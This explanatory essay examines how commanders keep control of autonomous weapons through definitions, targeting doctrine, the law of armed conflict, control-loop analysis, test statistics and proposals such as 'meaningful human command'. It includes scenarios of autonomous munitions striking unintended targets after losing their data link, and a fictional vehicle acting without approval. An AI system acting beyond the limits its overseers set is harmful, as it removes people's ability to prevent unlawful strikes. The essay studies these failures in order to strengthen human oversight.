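# How commanders control autonomous weapons before and during an operation

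## Commanders, operators and weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition comes from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on such weapons. Here, selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. Weapons that do both have existed for decades. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes several in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For instance, the Patriot air defence system and its naval counterpart Aegis date from the 1980s and have automatic modes for raids too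 large for human operators to handle.

The commander authorises the use of an autonomous weapon and sets its purpose and limits. The operator activates, watches or otherwise handles the weapon under the commander's orders. Soldiers who drop a guided bomb normally know what they are aiming at, but a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may know only what kind of object it will attack, within what area and during what period. The commander is still responsible for the result, and so needs some way to understand and direct the weapon.

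### How the United States classifies these weapons

The American directive classifies weapons by whether a human or the weapon selects the target. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a human has already selected, whereas an autonomous one can select targets itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon has an operator who can watch it and halt an engagement, but it still counts as autonomous because it will continue selecting and attacking targets if the operator does nothing.

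The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that technical sophistication matters little in this scheme. Two American munitions in Work's history show why. The CBU-105 is a guided dispenser that flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle with laser and infrared sensors. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, even though no person matches each skeet to a vehicle. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was autonomous because it could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers that nobody had yet located. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements (attacks on persons or objects that the human operators did not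 intend to be targets) was too high.

The categories came into dispute in 2026. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadline passed in early September, and by early October no report of a new text had appeared. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the weapons, as well as drones and missiles, because they think the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software.

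In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security in July, Noah Tan thinks the existing categories are mostly sound but need sharper boundaries. He gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether a human has still selected the targets. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group" but a model of tank is not, so a weapon free to attack any tank of that model would be autonomous. The directive has no rule on how long a formation still counts as a group after it breaks up. This gap is more pressing for a commander than the one Bondar and Mande describe, because it can arise mid-mission with a weapon that everyone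 had agreed to call semi-autonomous.

Tan also points out that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their users run them that way. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as one that an operator supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Different orders could therefore put such a drone in another category without any change to the machine, and outsiders may be unable to tell which orders applied. After a 2021 United Nations report on the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya without a data link to their operators, some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

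Part of the confusion comes from differing uses of the word "autonomy". Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a machine with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that is given a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. The directive's test is much less demanding. Tan notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets it.

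### One engagement from detection to strike

The military calls the series of actions that ends in an attack the detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain. Suppose a force has intelligence that several mobile missile launchers are somewhere in a valley, and it has a weapon like LOCAAS.

The commander decides that the launchers are worth attacking, chooses this weapon over a piloted aircraft, and sets where and for how long it will search. In doing so, the commander accepts some chance that the weapon will strike the wrong thing. The operator enters the search limits, confirms that the weapon carries the right library of approved target signatures, and launches it.

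After that, no person decides anything. The weapon flies to the valley, scans the ground, compares each object it senses with the library and attacks one that matches. The comparison therefore determines which launcher the weapon hits and when, and so who is nearby at the time.

In the same valley, a force armed with the CBU-105 would have to find a particular group of vehicles and choose to attack it before the operator released the weapon. Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of these steps: a human selects the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, but activates an autonomous weapon before it selects the target. A Patriot or Aegis crew in automatic mode also activates the system first, but its operators then watch the engagements and override the system if one looks wrong.

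### The decisions that come before launch

A kill chain shows only the last part of the human work behind an attack. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal scholar, uses NATO's 2008 targeting doctrine to describe the rest in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, which NATO published.

The process begins with politicians and diplomats. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, sets strategic goals and approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or transport lines. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns these into operational goals. A cycle of six phases follows:

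1. Staff work out what effects the goals require.
2. They develop individual targets, check them against intelligence, orders and the law, and rank them.
3. They analyse which weapons could produce the desired effect, and reject any that could not do so lawfully.
4. The commander assigns a weapon or unit to each target.
5. The assigned unit plans the mission in detail, down to the direction of attack and the daily movements of civilians, and carries it out.
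6. Staff assess the results, which feed back into the first phase.

During the fifth phase, humans reach a point after which they can no longer influence the violence that follows. For a sniper, this point is pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight, it comes after launch, when there is no longer time to reprogram the missile. For a platform sent to find and attack tanks in an area, it comes at launch. Roorda argues that the decision to pass this point matters more than any other, and that whoever makes it needs to know at least five things: the current situation, how the weapon will function and what its effects will be, how the situation might change before the effect occurs, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the orders and the law require.

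From this he concludes that humans stay in control of autonomous weapons, because every launch follows a human decision based on extensive planning. I think a reader new to the field should accept about half of that.

 

According to Roorda, NATO staff distinguish a target they have individually examined and approved (enemy vehicle X at location Y) from one that only belongs to an approved set (enemy vehicles of a certain type). When a vehicle of the approved type appears during an operation, staff must collect more data and obtain approval before anyone attacks it. With an autonomous weapon, people examine the type of target and the area in advance, but the weapon attacks when its sensors find a match, without anyone having examined that particular vehicle.

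### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict places three duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Roorda traces them to Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction (articles 48, 51 and 52 of Additional Protocol I) requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives. These include enemy combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality (articles 51 and 57) forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule on precautions (article 57) requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. It also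 requires them to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Critics of autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch among them, have argued that a machine could not tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian deaths against military gain. Roorda replies that no rule requires a weapon to do either. The duties bind people, and a crude weapon can be lawful in a place where it has nothing civilian to hit. An American mine called CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, fits his argument well. It lay in deep water, listened for the acoustic signature of hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. (The US directive excludes mines, so CAPTOR does not officially count as an autonomous weapon.)

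This reply is a persuasive reading of the law, but it leaves the whole burden on the person who decides. Proportionality is the hardest part, because expected harm and expected advantage both depend on which target the weapon strikes and who is nearby when it does. NATO's doctrine requires only the precautions that were reasonably feasible when the person made the decision, without the benefit of hindsight. It also does not excuse recklessness or wilful blindness, so a commander cannot escape these duties by choosing not to find out.

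### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Much of the public debate reduces these questions to a person's place in a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" with full autonomy. In Work's more literal usage, a weapon with a human in the loop completes a step and waits for a person to act before it continues, while a weapon with a human on the loop continues by itself under the supervision of a person who can abort.

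These usages lead to opposite conclusions about the CBU-105. Under the Congressional Research Service's scheme, it has a human in the loop because a person chose the group of vehicles. Work uses the same weapon to show why a human in the loop can be impractical, because the skeets strike within seconds of release and 40 operators would have to approve or abort 40 attacks. The phrase can therefore mean either a person who approves each strike or one who released a weapon some time ago and has no further role.

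Even with an agreed meaning, the phrases describe only a person's position in the sequence, not what that person's display shows, how much time there is to act on it, or whether a command will reach the weapon. When the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, its crew made the decision to fire. Work attributes the error to cognitive overload among commanders who were dealing with aircraft and gunboats at once, close to a commercial air route. His suggestion that better automation might have prevented it is speculative, but the case shows that a person can make the decision to fire while badly misunderstanding the situation.

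American policy requires neither arrangement. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service takes to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon but need not control it manually.

### Authorising an attack without knowing the target

When a commander approves a strike on a particular bridge, staff can study the bridge and its surroundings beforehand, and the approval covers one attack. Approval of an autonomous weapon covers attacks on any object in the search area that matches the weapon's target library, at any time until the search ends. The weapon may carry out one attack, several or none.

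The area that a weapon may have to search grows quickly with the time since launch. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and has since retired, flew to the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can travel up to 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the circle is four times as large, and other ships may have sailed into it.

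The legal duties apply across that whole range. A commander who cannot be satisfied that the likely attacks within it would be lawful must narrow it or cancel the mission. Roorda suggests narrowing it by, for example, using a smaller area, a shorter mission or target types that do not resemble anything civilian nearby. He also notes that, paradoxically, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one because its responses are harder to foresee. The history of LOCAAS is consistent with this, since Pentagon leaders worried most about larger search areas and longer missions. Work holds that when a weapon's behaviour is uncertain, humans must take responsibility for the uncertainty and the resulting spread of outcomes. The commander therefore needs some idea, before the operator launches the weapon, of how widely the outcomes could vary.

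## What a control structure is and what it must provide

A control structure is the arrangement of people, procedures, equipment and documents through which a commander directs a weapon and learns what it is doing. For an autonomous weapon, this includes the commander's orders, the staff who draft them, the operator, the operator's display, the data link and the settings in the weapon's software. A weapon without a data link still has a control structure, but a more limited one, because the commander has to give it all its direction before launch.

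The term "control structure" comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out the theory behind it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She traces accidents to inadequate control, so a weapon can work as its makers intended and still cause an accident. She argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that investigators should go beyond assigning blame and study every factor, including the organisation around the machine.

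### Leveson's control loop

In this model, a controller is a person or a computer with a goal. It has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls, and a rule for choosing what to do. It changes the thing through control actions and receives feedback about the result. A driver with good reflexes and working brakes will still brake too late on an icy road if the driver's process model is wrong and the driver thinks the road is dry.

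Thomas (2018), in *STPA intro*, lists what a process model contains: the current state of the system, the ways in which that state can change, and the relationships that must hold between its parts. For a commander, these might be where the weapon is, what would cause it to attack, and how far it must stay from friendly troops. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about nuclear safety, similarly hold that control needs a model of the system, observability (a way to find out its state), controllability (a way to change that state) and a preference function (a ranking of better and worse outcomes). Each is necessary. For example, excellent video of the weapon is not enough for control, because the commander must also be able to recall the weapon and tell when to do so.

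Control has often failed in war when people, rather than autonomous weapons, made every decision to fire. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly from the US Army Research Laboratory, give several examples. In 2015, American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Their process model was wrong because they had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban target. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, British forces underestimated the defenders. Poor communications then made it hard to judge how the battle was going, so feedback did not correct the mistake.

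Controllers can also misuse the actions they have. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Leveson's theory list four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may omit it when it is needed, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late.

### Four loitering munitions against air-defence radars

Suppose a commander wants to silence enemy air-defence radars for an hour so that helicopters can cross a valley. The force has four loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area, search for targets and dive on them.

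Instructions pass down through several levels. The commander sets the purpose, the search area, the time limit and the types of radar that the munitions may attack. The operator enters these limits at a ground station and launches the munitions. The ground station encodes the settings and sends them over the data link. Software in each munition then steers it, compares radar signals with a stored library and starts the dive.

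Reports travel the other way. Each munition sends its position, its remaining fuel and any radar it has detected. The ground station displays this on a screen, and the operator tells the commander what seems important. Each level has its own process model, and these models can disagree without anyone noticing. The munition has a signal library and a map, the operator has the screen, and the commander has the operator's reports and what the staff know about friendly troops and civilians.

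Leveson and Thomas built a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this kind of diagram. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes how analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions and then work out what could cause them. Here, the losses might include civilian deaths, the destruction of a friendly radar, or helicopters crossing while an enemy radar is still working. One control action is the order to stop searching, which is unsafe to withhold when a friendly radar unit drives into the valley and unsafe to give while the helicopters are still crossing. The order may also come too late, after a munition has started its dive, or lapse too early, if an operator resumes the search before the friendly unit has left.

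Now suppose the friendly radar arrives and nobody gives the order. There are several possible explanations:

- The friendly unit reported its move to another headquarters, so the commander's process model is out of date.
- The screen shows the last position received from each munition, and the operator takes it for the current one.
- Standing orders allow only the commander to stop the search, and the commander is busy elsewhere.
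- The operator sends the order, but a ridge blocks the signal.

A better target-recognition system in the munition might not prevent any of these.

The commander's goal can also be lost as orders pass down to the munitions. If the enemy switches off its radars when the munitions appear, the commander has achieved that goal. But the munitions are programmed only with signal types, an area and a time limit. If a radar comes back on after the last helicopter has passed, they will attack it, even though the military advantage that the commander weighed against the risk to civilians may be largely gone.

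### How CNA turned 565 risks into questions

The loop shows what kinds of failure can occur, but a buyer or commander needs a more detailed list. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) gives one, compiled for the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the US Navy's federally funded research centre.

The researchers read almost 200 documents, including campaign literature against autonomous weapons, national AI strategies, targeting doctrine and work on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and extracted 4,641 concerns. They removed duplicates and any concern that autonomy had not introduced, that had no legal or ethical side, or that nobody could measure or test. This left 565 "risk elements", each worded as a question, in 13 groups. Defense Department specialists reviewed the list, and some objected to entries that contradicted their organisation's position.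 The researchers kept those entries because they wanted to record what people worried about and had no authority to settle the disputes.

An engineer can turn each question into a contract requirement by rewording it as a statement. For example, "Can the system recognise symbols such as a Red Cross?" becomes "The system shall recognise symbols such as a Red Cross." The programme manager then separates the requirements the system must meet from those that would be nice to have. Any remaining risk passes to the commander who receives the system.

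The commander's legal adviser can use the same questions as a checklist. One of them is whether the system can report a malfunction to its operator. If jamming or bad weather could cut the link, the system may be unable to do so, and the commander must reduce the risk, accept it or leave the system behind.

This is an advance on policy language. As Stumborg and colleagues point out, nobody can measure whether human judgement is "appropriate" or human control is "meaningful", whereas engineers can test whether a system reports a malfunction. But 565 questions are far too many for a commander short of time, and Stumborg and colleagues deliberately did not rank them. Counting mentions would have been a poor way to do so, because only two of the documents raised a system's ability to recognise surrender, which obviously matters.

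A list also doesn't show how the answers to its separate questions depend on each other. For example, a munition in flight needs its data link to report its fuel, warn of a fault, ask for guidance and accept an order to stop. If the enemy jams the link, all four answers change from yes to no. A diagram of the control structure would show this dependence immediately.

### What the questions ask about understanding and guidance

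About 50 of the questions concern command and control, and about 40 concern "human-machine teaming". Several are about the commander's process model, such as whether commanders know which of their systems can learn during an operation and understand that these systems may behave unexpectedly. Others are about feedback, such as whether the system can report ammunition levels, or predict when it will leave the conditions it was designed for and how serious that would be.

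The questions on guidance are about what a commander can change. Can the commander restrict the system's actions before handing control to it? Can the operator set a minimum confidence level below which the system must ask for approval, or make it check in and wait for an acknowledgement before continuing? Can the operator end an engagement that has become too complex or too fast to follow?

Most of the questions are about the machine, which makes them weak tests of the operator's understanding. A system can pass the test "can it communicate critical messages?" while its operator is looking at another screen. A better question, on teaming, is whether an operator who has to take over when the autonomous functions fail will have been engaged enough to understand the situation in time. Someone would have to put realistic operators through realistic failures and time them, since inspecting the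 equipment can't answer the question.

The wording of the questions can also mislead, because "yes" is usually the reassuring answer but not always. One question asks whether the system can engage a newly detected target that is not on any list, without validation from a human operator. If that question became a requirement as written, the manufacturer would have to build what many of the source documents warned against. Another asks whether the system can detect that its operator is under too much stress to decide soundly, and then make decisions alone that would normally need human oversight. A designer might consider that a safeguard, but a commander might consider it a loss of control at the worst possible moment. Somebody has to decide which answer is wanted before either question can go into a contract or a checklist.

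The questions about losing the link show most clearly what a commander has to decide. They cover whether the system can continue its last task, circle and wait, return to base, destroy itself, or refrain from attacking any target that a human has not already selected. The commander must choose among these options, and each has a drawback for the four munitions. If they stop attacking whenever they lose contact, the enemy can protect its radars with a jammer. If they carry on, the commander can rely only on the limits set before launch. If they return, they arrive armed over friendly troops. Another question is whether the system is barred from places where the link might degrade, which could rule out hunting air defences altogether.

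### Five functions

Others define control to cover more than a single operation. In 2019, Australia submitted a paper to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons about its "system of control", whose layers run from design, legal review and testing, through training and rules for the use of force, to evaluation afterwards. In 2021, Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework for human oversight that combines technical, socio-technical and governance controls. They applied it to the controls the Dutch military already used and found gaps in how those controls covered autonomous weapons.

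With layers, no single person or device has to catch every error, but layers can also create false confidence. A munition may have passed its legal review and tests years earlier, under conditions unlike those in the valley, and neither would help a commander who did not know this.

Leveson's loop and the longer timescale together suggest five functions that a control structure must provide. The first is prior knowledge of the weapon and the place, which the commander needs to form a process model. The next two are control actions, namely limits that the commander sets before launch and interventions that are possible after it. The last two are feedback that becomes urgent once the weapon is launched and information that is useful only after the operation is over.

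| Function | Part of the loop | Example with the four munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Process model | How often the seeker confuses a civilian weather radar with a military one |
| Operating limits | Control actions before launch | One valley, 60 minutes, two types of radar, at most four attacks |
| Feedback | Information during the operation | A report that a munition has found a radar, with its position |
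| Intervention | Control actions after launch | An order to stop searching or break off a dive |
| Records | Information after the operation | The signal that a munition matched before it dived |

The table omits the goal because the commander has to supply it. Records belong in the loop because they correct the process model before the next mission and let others judge the commander's decision. CNA groups its questions about documents from before an operation separately from those about logs made during it. But Stumborg and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to require logs from disposable systems.

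One function can partly make up for another. The CAPTOR mine gave its users little feedback once it was in place, but it lay in deep water and attacked only submarines, so these tight limits provided most of the control. Prior knowledge is harder to replace. Without it, a commander cannot know which limits would be tight enough or recognise a report that should cause alarm.

### Control, command and "meaningful human control"

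Soldiers and engineers use the word "control" differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) cites Australian military doctrine, which defines command by five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. It defines control more narrowly, as authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, including responsibility for carrying out orders. Both are kinds of authority, which a commander can hold without knowing what is happening. Neither these definitions nor the US Defense Department's definition of command and control, "the exercise of authority and direction", mentions feedback.

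In what follows, "control" has Leveson's meaning. A commander has control to the extent that the weapon's behaviour stays within the bounds the commander intended, and can lose it without losing any authority.

"Meaningful human control" is a political phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to Madison and colleagues, it starts from the premises that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, does not provide enough control. Hepworth and colleagues report that Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020) proposed four elements common to existing definitions: operators with training and clear information, the ability for them to intervene in time, a predictable and well-tested system, and someone accountable throughout the system's life.

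These elements cover most of the five functions, but they do not specify how much of each is enough. States disagree about this. Some want direct oversight, while others are satisfied with limits programmed in advance. The UN expert group has since switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". CNA takes no side, and notes that nobody has shown that control reduces risk more than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that American policy requires.

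### The case for "meaningful human command"

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. Leaders explain the purpose of a mission and the risks they will accept, then let subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. Under the proposal, the machine would take the subordinate's place.

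They argue that an enemy can jam a continuous link, that waiting for human approval loses the speed that made autonomy attractive, and that armies already assign responsibility through command. All three arguments count against a rule that someone must watch the weapon and be able to stop it at every moment. They define meaningful human control in nearly that way, as direct oversight and intervention. The four elements that Ekelhof and Eklund identified are less demanding, since an operator could satisfy them with a good briefing, strict limits and occasional contact.

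Their main illustration is a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander orders an autonomous ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to hospital and to prioritize concealment over speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway along the detour, and approves.

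The paper counts this as a success for mission command, and for an ambulance it probably is. Waiting by the tree could have killed the patient, and the commander could still have redirected the vehicle once the link returned. But one of the loitering munitions might be told to stay north of a river and to report before crossing, then detect a radar 300 metres to the south, lose the link and attack. The commander may have chosen the river as the limit because there is a town on the other side. Later approval cannot undo a strike, so a commander needs to know before launch which limits will hold when the link fails. Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, relied on instructions written in advance for such situations.

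The example also provides little evidence about whether machines can do what the proposal needs. An earlier assessment by Robert Bunker reached mixed conclusions about whether four principles of mission command could apply to machines: shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that all four can, citing recent progress in AI and the literature, but their worked demonstration uses the fictional vehicle. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined a machine's understanding, let alone measured it.

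Human subordinates show how they understand the mission before they leave. Madison and colleagues describe how subordinates in the US Army restate the mission in a confirmation briefing and explain in detail how they will carry it out in a back briefing, so that the commander can catch mistakes. The vehicle in the evacuation story also gives a back briefing. But a munition that only repeats its coordinates proves that the message arrived, not that its software will handle an unforeseen case as the commander would wish. A simulated run against awkward cases, such as a radar just outside the boundary, would be a better equivalent of a back briefing.

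Engineers would call command without feedback open-loop control, like a garden sprinkler on a timer, which runs whether or not it is raining. This works well while conditions match the plan. But the longer a munition searches without contact, the more the valley may change, and nobody can correct for those changes. The commander keeps full authority and responsibility throughout, but controls only what the limits in the munition enforce. Hepworth and colleagues seem to accept much of this, since they list two-way communication among the requirements of their proposal. They are therefore arguing for less frequent feedback, and they leave the commander to judge how long the munition may go without contact.

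### The software between the commander and the weapon

So far the munitions have found their own targets, but in many forces, software that assigns weapons to targets will increasingly sit between the commander and the munitions. Bondar and Mande, researchers at CSIS, want to count this software as part of the weapon system. They see it as the only way to manage numbers like those in Ukraine, where one strike with a small piloted drone takes three to six people and the army uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. They also report that the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires "controllability" of AI systems themselves, meaning that people can monitor the outcomes and take corrective action.

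Leveson's model supports them on control. Assignment software is another controller, with its own process model and feedback, and it can fail even when every munition works perfectly. Suppose the software sends a munition to search for an enemy radar at a position recorded two hours ago. The enemy has since moved, and a friendly unit with a captured radar of the same type has moved in. The munition detects the captured radar, identifies it as a match, and attacks it. A commander who had studied only the munition would have no reason to expect this.

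One of CNA's questions is whether the people responsible for one phase of an operation learn which machine decisions they have "inherited" from an earlier phase. Stumborg and colleagues add that the Pentagon wants to replace fixed kill chains with "kill webs", which assemble sensors and weapons from whatever is available, perhaps at the last moment. Nobody could then draw the full control structure in advance, so a commander would have to approve the kinds of component that may join it.

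Bondar and Mande would count as an autonomous weapon any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program that plans fuel deliveries. A narrower definition is more useful to the commander, one that covers only components in which an error could change what the weapon strikes, where or when. That includes the stale radar position and the signal library, even if the people who maintain them never handle a weapon.

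## What a commander must know about the weapon before using it

Before anyone launches the four loitering munitions into the valley, the commander needs to know how they work, how well they perform under stated conditions, and whether today's conditions match those. Suppose the munitions picked the right transmitter 19 times out of 20 in trials over open desert. A commander who knew this could still send them into a valley with a civilian weather radar, which the testers never tried them against.

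Robert Work's fourth principle, in his CNAS paper, is that anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must have "sufficient information" about its expected performance and capabilities, the doctrine for using it, the intended target, the environment and the context, including whether civilians are present. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* finds a similar duty in a political declaration on military AI, under which commanders should exercise "appropriate care", and adds commanders' own training on the system to the list.

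Work does not specify how much information is sufficient. He also ties it to judging an attack on "a specific target", but the commander of an autonomous weapon has no specific target to judge. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets a standard that suits these weapons better. It holds that users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. In the ICRC's view, launching a weapon against enemy vehicles without knowing what else could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. On that reading, a commander who did so would break the law even if the weapon hit only enemy vehicles.

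### What the commander needs personally

Commanders need a thorough understanding of an autonomous weapon's risks, including how it may fail under specific conditions, according to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises a three-part series in International Law Studies, the law journal of the US Naval War College. They do not need to write code, just as they are not expected to know the physics of a bullet, and specialists can supply the technical detail. The series emphasises the commander's role more than public debate usually does. Commanders' choices before launch may matter more than a last-minute intervention by a tired or overloaded operator.

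This division of labour works well for the weapon's mechanism. The commander needs to know only what the sensor measures, what counts as a match, and what could be mistaken for one. Engineers can handle the other details. Staff can also handle the performance data, provided they put it in a form the commander can use, such as the number of wrong strikes to expect on the mission.

Checking whether the test conditions match today's is harder to delegate, because different people know about each. The engineer knows that the trials included no weather radars, and the intelligence officer knows that the airfield in the valley has one. Neither has any reason to mention this to the other unless someone compares the two descriptions. The commander need not make the comparison personally, but must make sure that somebody has and must hear about the differences. Stumborg and colleagues, who compiled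 CNA's 565 questions, ask about gaps between specialists, such as whether the commander's legal staff understand the technology well enough and whether technical and procurement officials double-check the legal reviews. The comparison could go in the "advance control directive" that Devitt proposes, a document drawn up before an autonomous system is deployed.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

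Suppose a different weapon searches for and attacks vehicles. Its classifier, the software that separates targets from everything else the sensor picks up, detects 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. The commander needs to know how many of the flagged vehicles will really be targets, which also depends on how many of the vehicles in the area are targets.

| | 10 targets among 1,000 vehicles | 500 targets among 1,000 vehicles |
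|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly flagged | 9.5 | 475 |
| Other vehicles wrongly flagged | 9.9 | 5 |
| Share of detections that are wrong | 51% | 1% |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 97% |

A classifier that finds nearly all targets may also wrongly flag 1% of other vehicles. In an area with ten targets and 990 other vehicles, it flags about ten of each, so about half its detections are wrong. Only about one detection in a hundred is wrong if the area has as many targets as other vehicles.

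Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the classifier sorts correctly, is higher in the area where half the detections are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would also score 99% there. A commander who used overall accuracy to choose between the two areas would choose the wrong one.

Let d be the detection rate, f the rate of wrong flags among other vehicles, and p the share of vehicles that are targets. The share of detections that are wrong is then

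f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

The manufacturer can supply d and f, but only intelligence staff can estimate p. This classifier keeps wrong detections below 5% of the total only where more than one vehicle in six is a target. That share also changes during the operation. If a first wave of weapons destroys 490 of the 500 targets in the second area, only 10 of the remaining 510 vehicles will be targets, and a later wave using the same software will be wrong in about a third of its detections.

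One of CNA's questions is whether the false-positive rate is known and below an acceptable limit set beforehand. This classifier would pass in both areas, so CNA should also ask about the share of targets in the place where the force will use the weapon. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. The example supports that criticism, which applies equally to a manufacturer who advertises a single number.

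The 1% is an average, and the rate for one kind of object may be much higher. If one in a hundred of the civilian vehicles in the trial was a milk tanker, and the classifier flagged every milk tanker but no other civilian vehicles, the test report would give a false-flag rate of 1%. In a dairy valley where a fifth of civilian vehicles are milk tankers, the rate would be 20%, and with ten targets present there would be about 20 wrong detections for each correct one.

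Someone also has to choose how closely an object must match the target profile before the weapon attacks. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that humans set both the profile and this confidence level before launch. A commander who has heard only "95%" doesn't know that anyone made this choice. Suppose a stricter level cut detections to 80% of targets and wrong flags to 0.1% of other vehicles. With ten targets among 1,000 vehicles, the classifier would flag eight targets and about one other vehicle, so one detection in nine would be wrong instead of one in two. But it would miss two targets instead of an average of 0.5.

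### Test reports and conditions of use

A test report should help the commander decide whether to use this weapon or another. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and that humans made most of those mistakes. An autonomous weapon might make fewer such mistakes, but testers can establish this only by having people and the weapon judge the same scenes. CNA asks whether anyone has set a threshold for adequate testing that accounts for how crewed systems perform and for the risk of having no autonomous system. The comparison may also matter legally, since according to the ICRC the rules on precautions may require a force to choose a non-autonomous weapon if that is feasible and would let a human intervene in time to reduce civilian harm.

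A small trial cannot show that a classifier's error rate is very low. If a classifier flags none of 300 civilian vehicles as targets, analysts can be 95% confident that its true rate of wrong flags is below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 vehicles and no errors. The result holds only for vehicles and conditions like those in the trial. If darkness, snow and smoke affect the sensor in different ways, testers need a separate trial for each, and more for the combinations.

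No force can afford to do all of that in the field, so testers turn to simulation, which may leave out whatever would have fooled the weapon. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether testers checked simulated data against real data, and whether they documented every factor that would put the weapon in surroundings the simulation did not reproduce faithfully. They also ask whether the test operators were representative of the people who will use the weapon in service. A system that works for the manufacturer's engineers may not work for a 20-year-old soldier who hasn't slept.

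The most useful of Stumborg and colleagues' testing questions for a commander is whether testers pushed the system to its breaking point, so that operators know where it is. A commander can act on a finding such as "the error rate rises sharply once dust cuts visibility below 800 metres", but not on an average over 40 trial days, even if it comes from the same data. Stumborg and colleagues also want red teams, testers who play the enemy, to try to make the system behave inappropriately.

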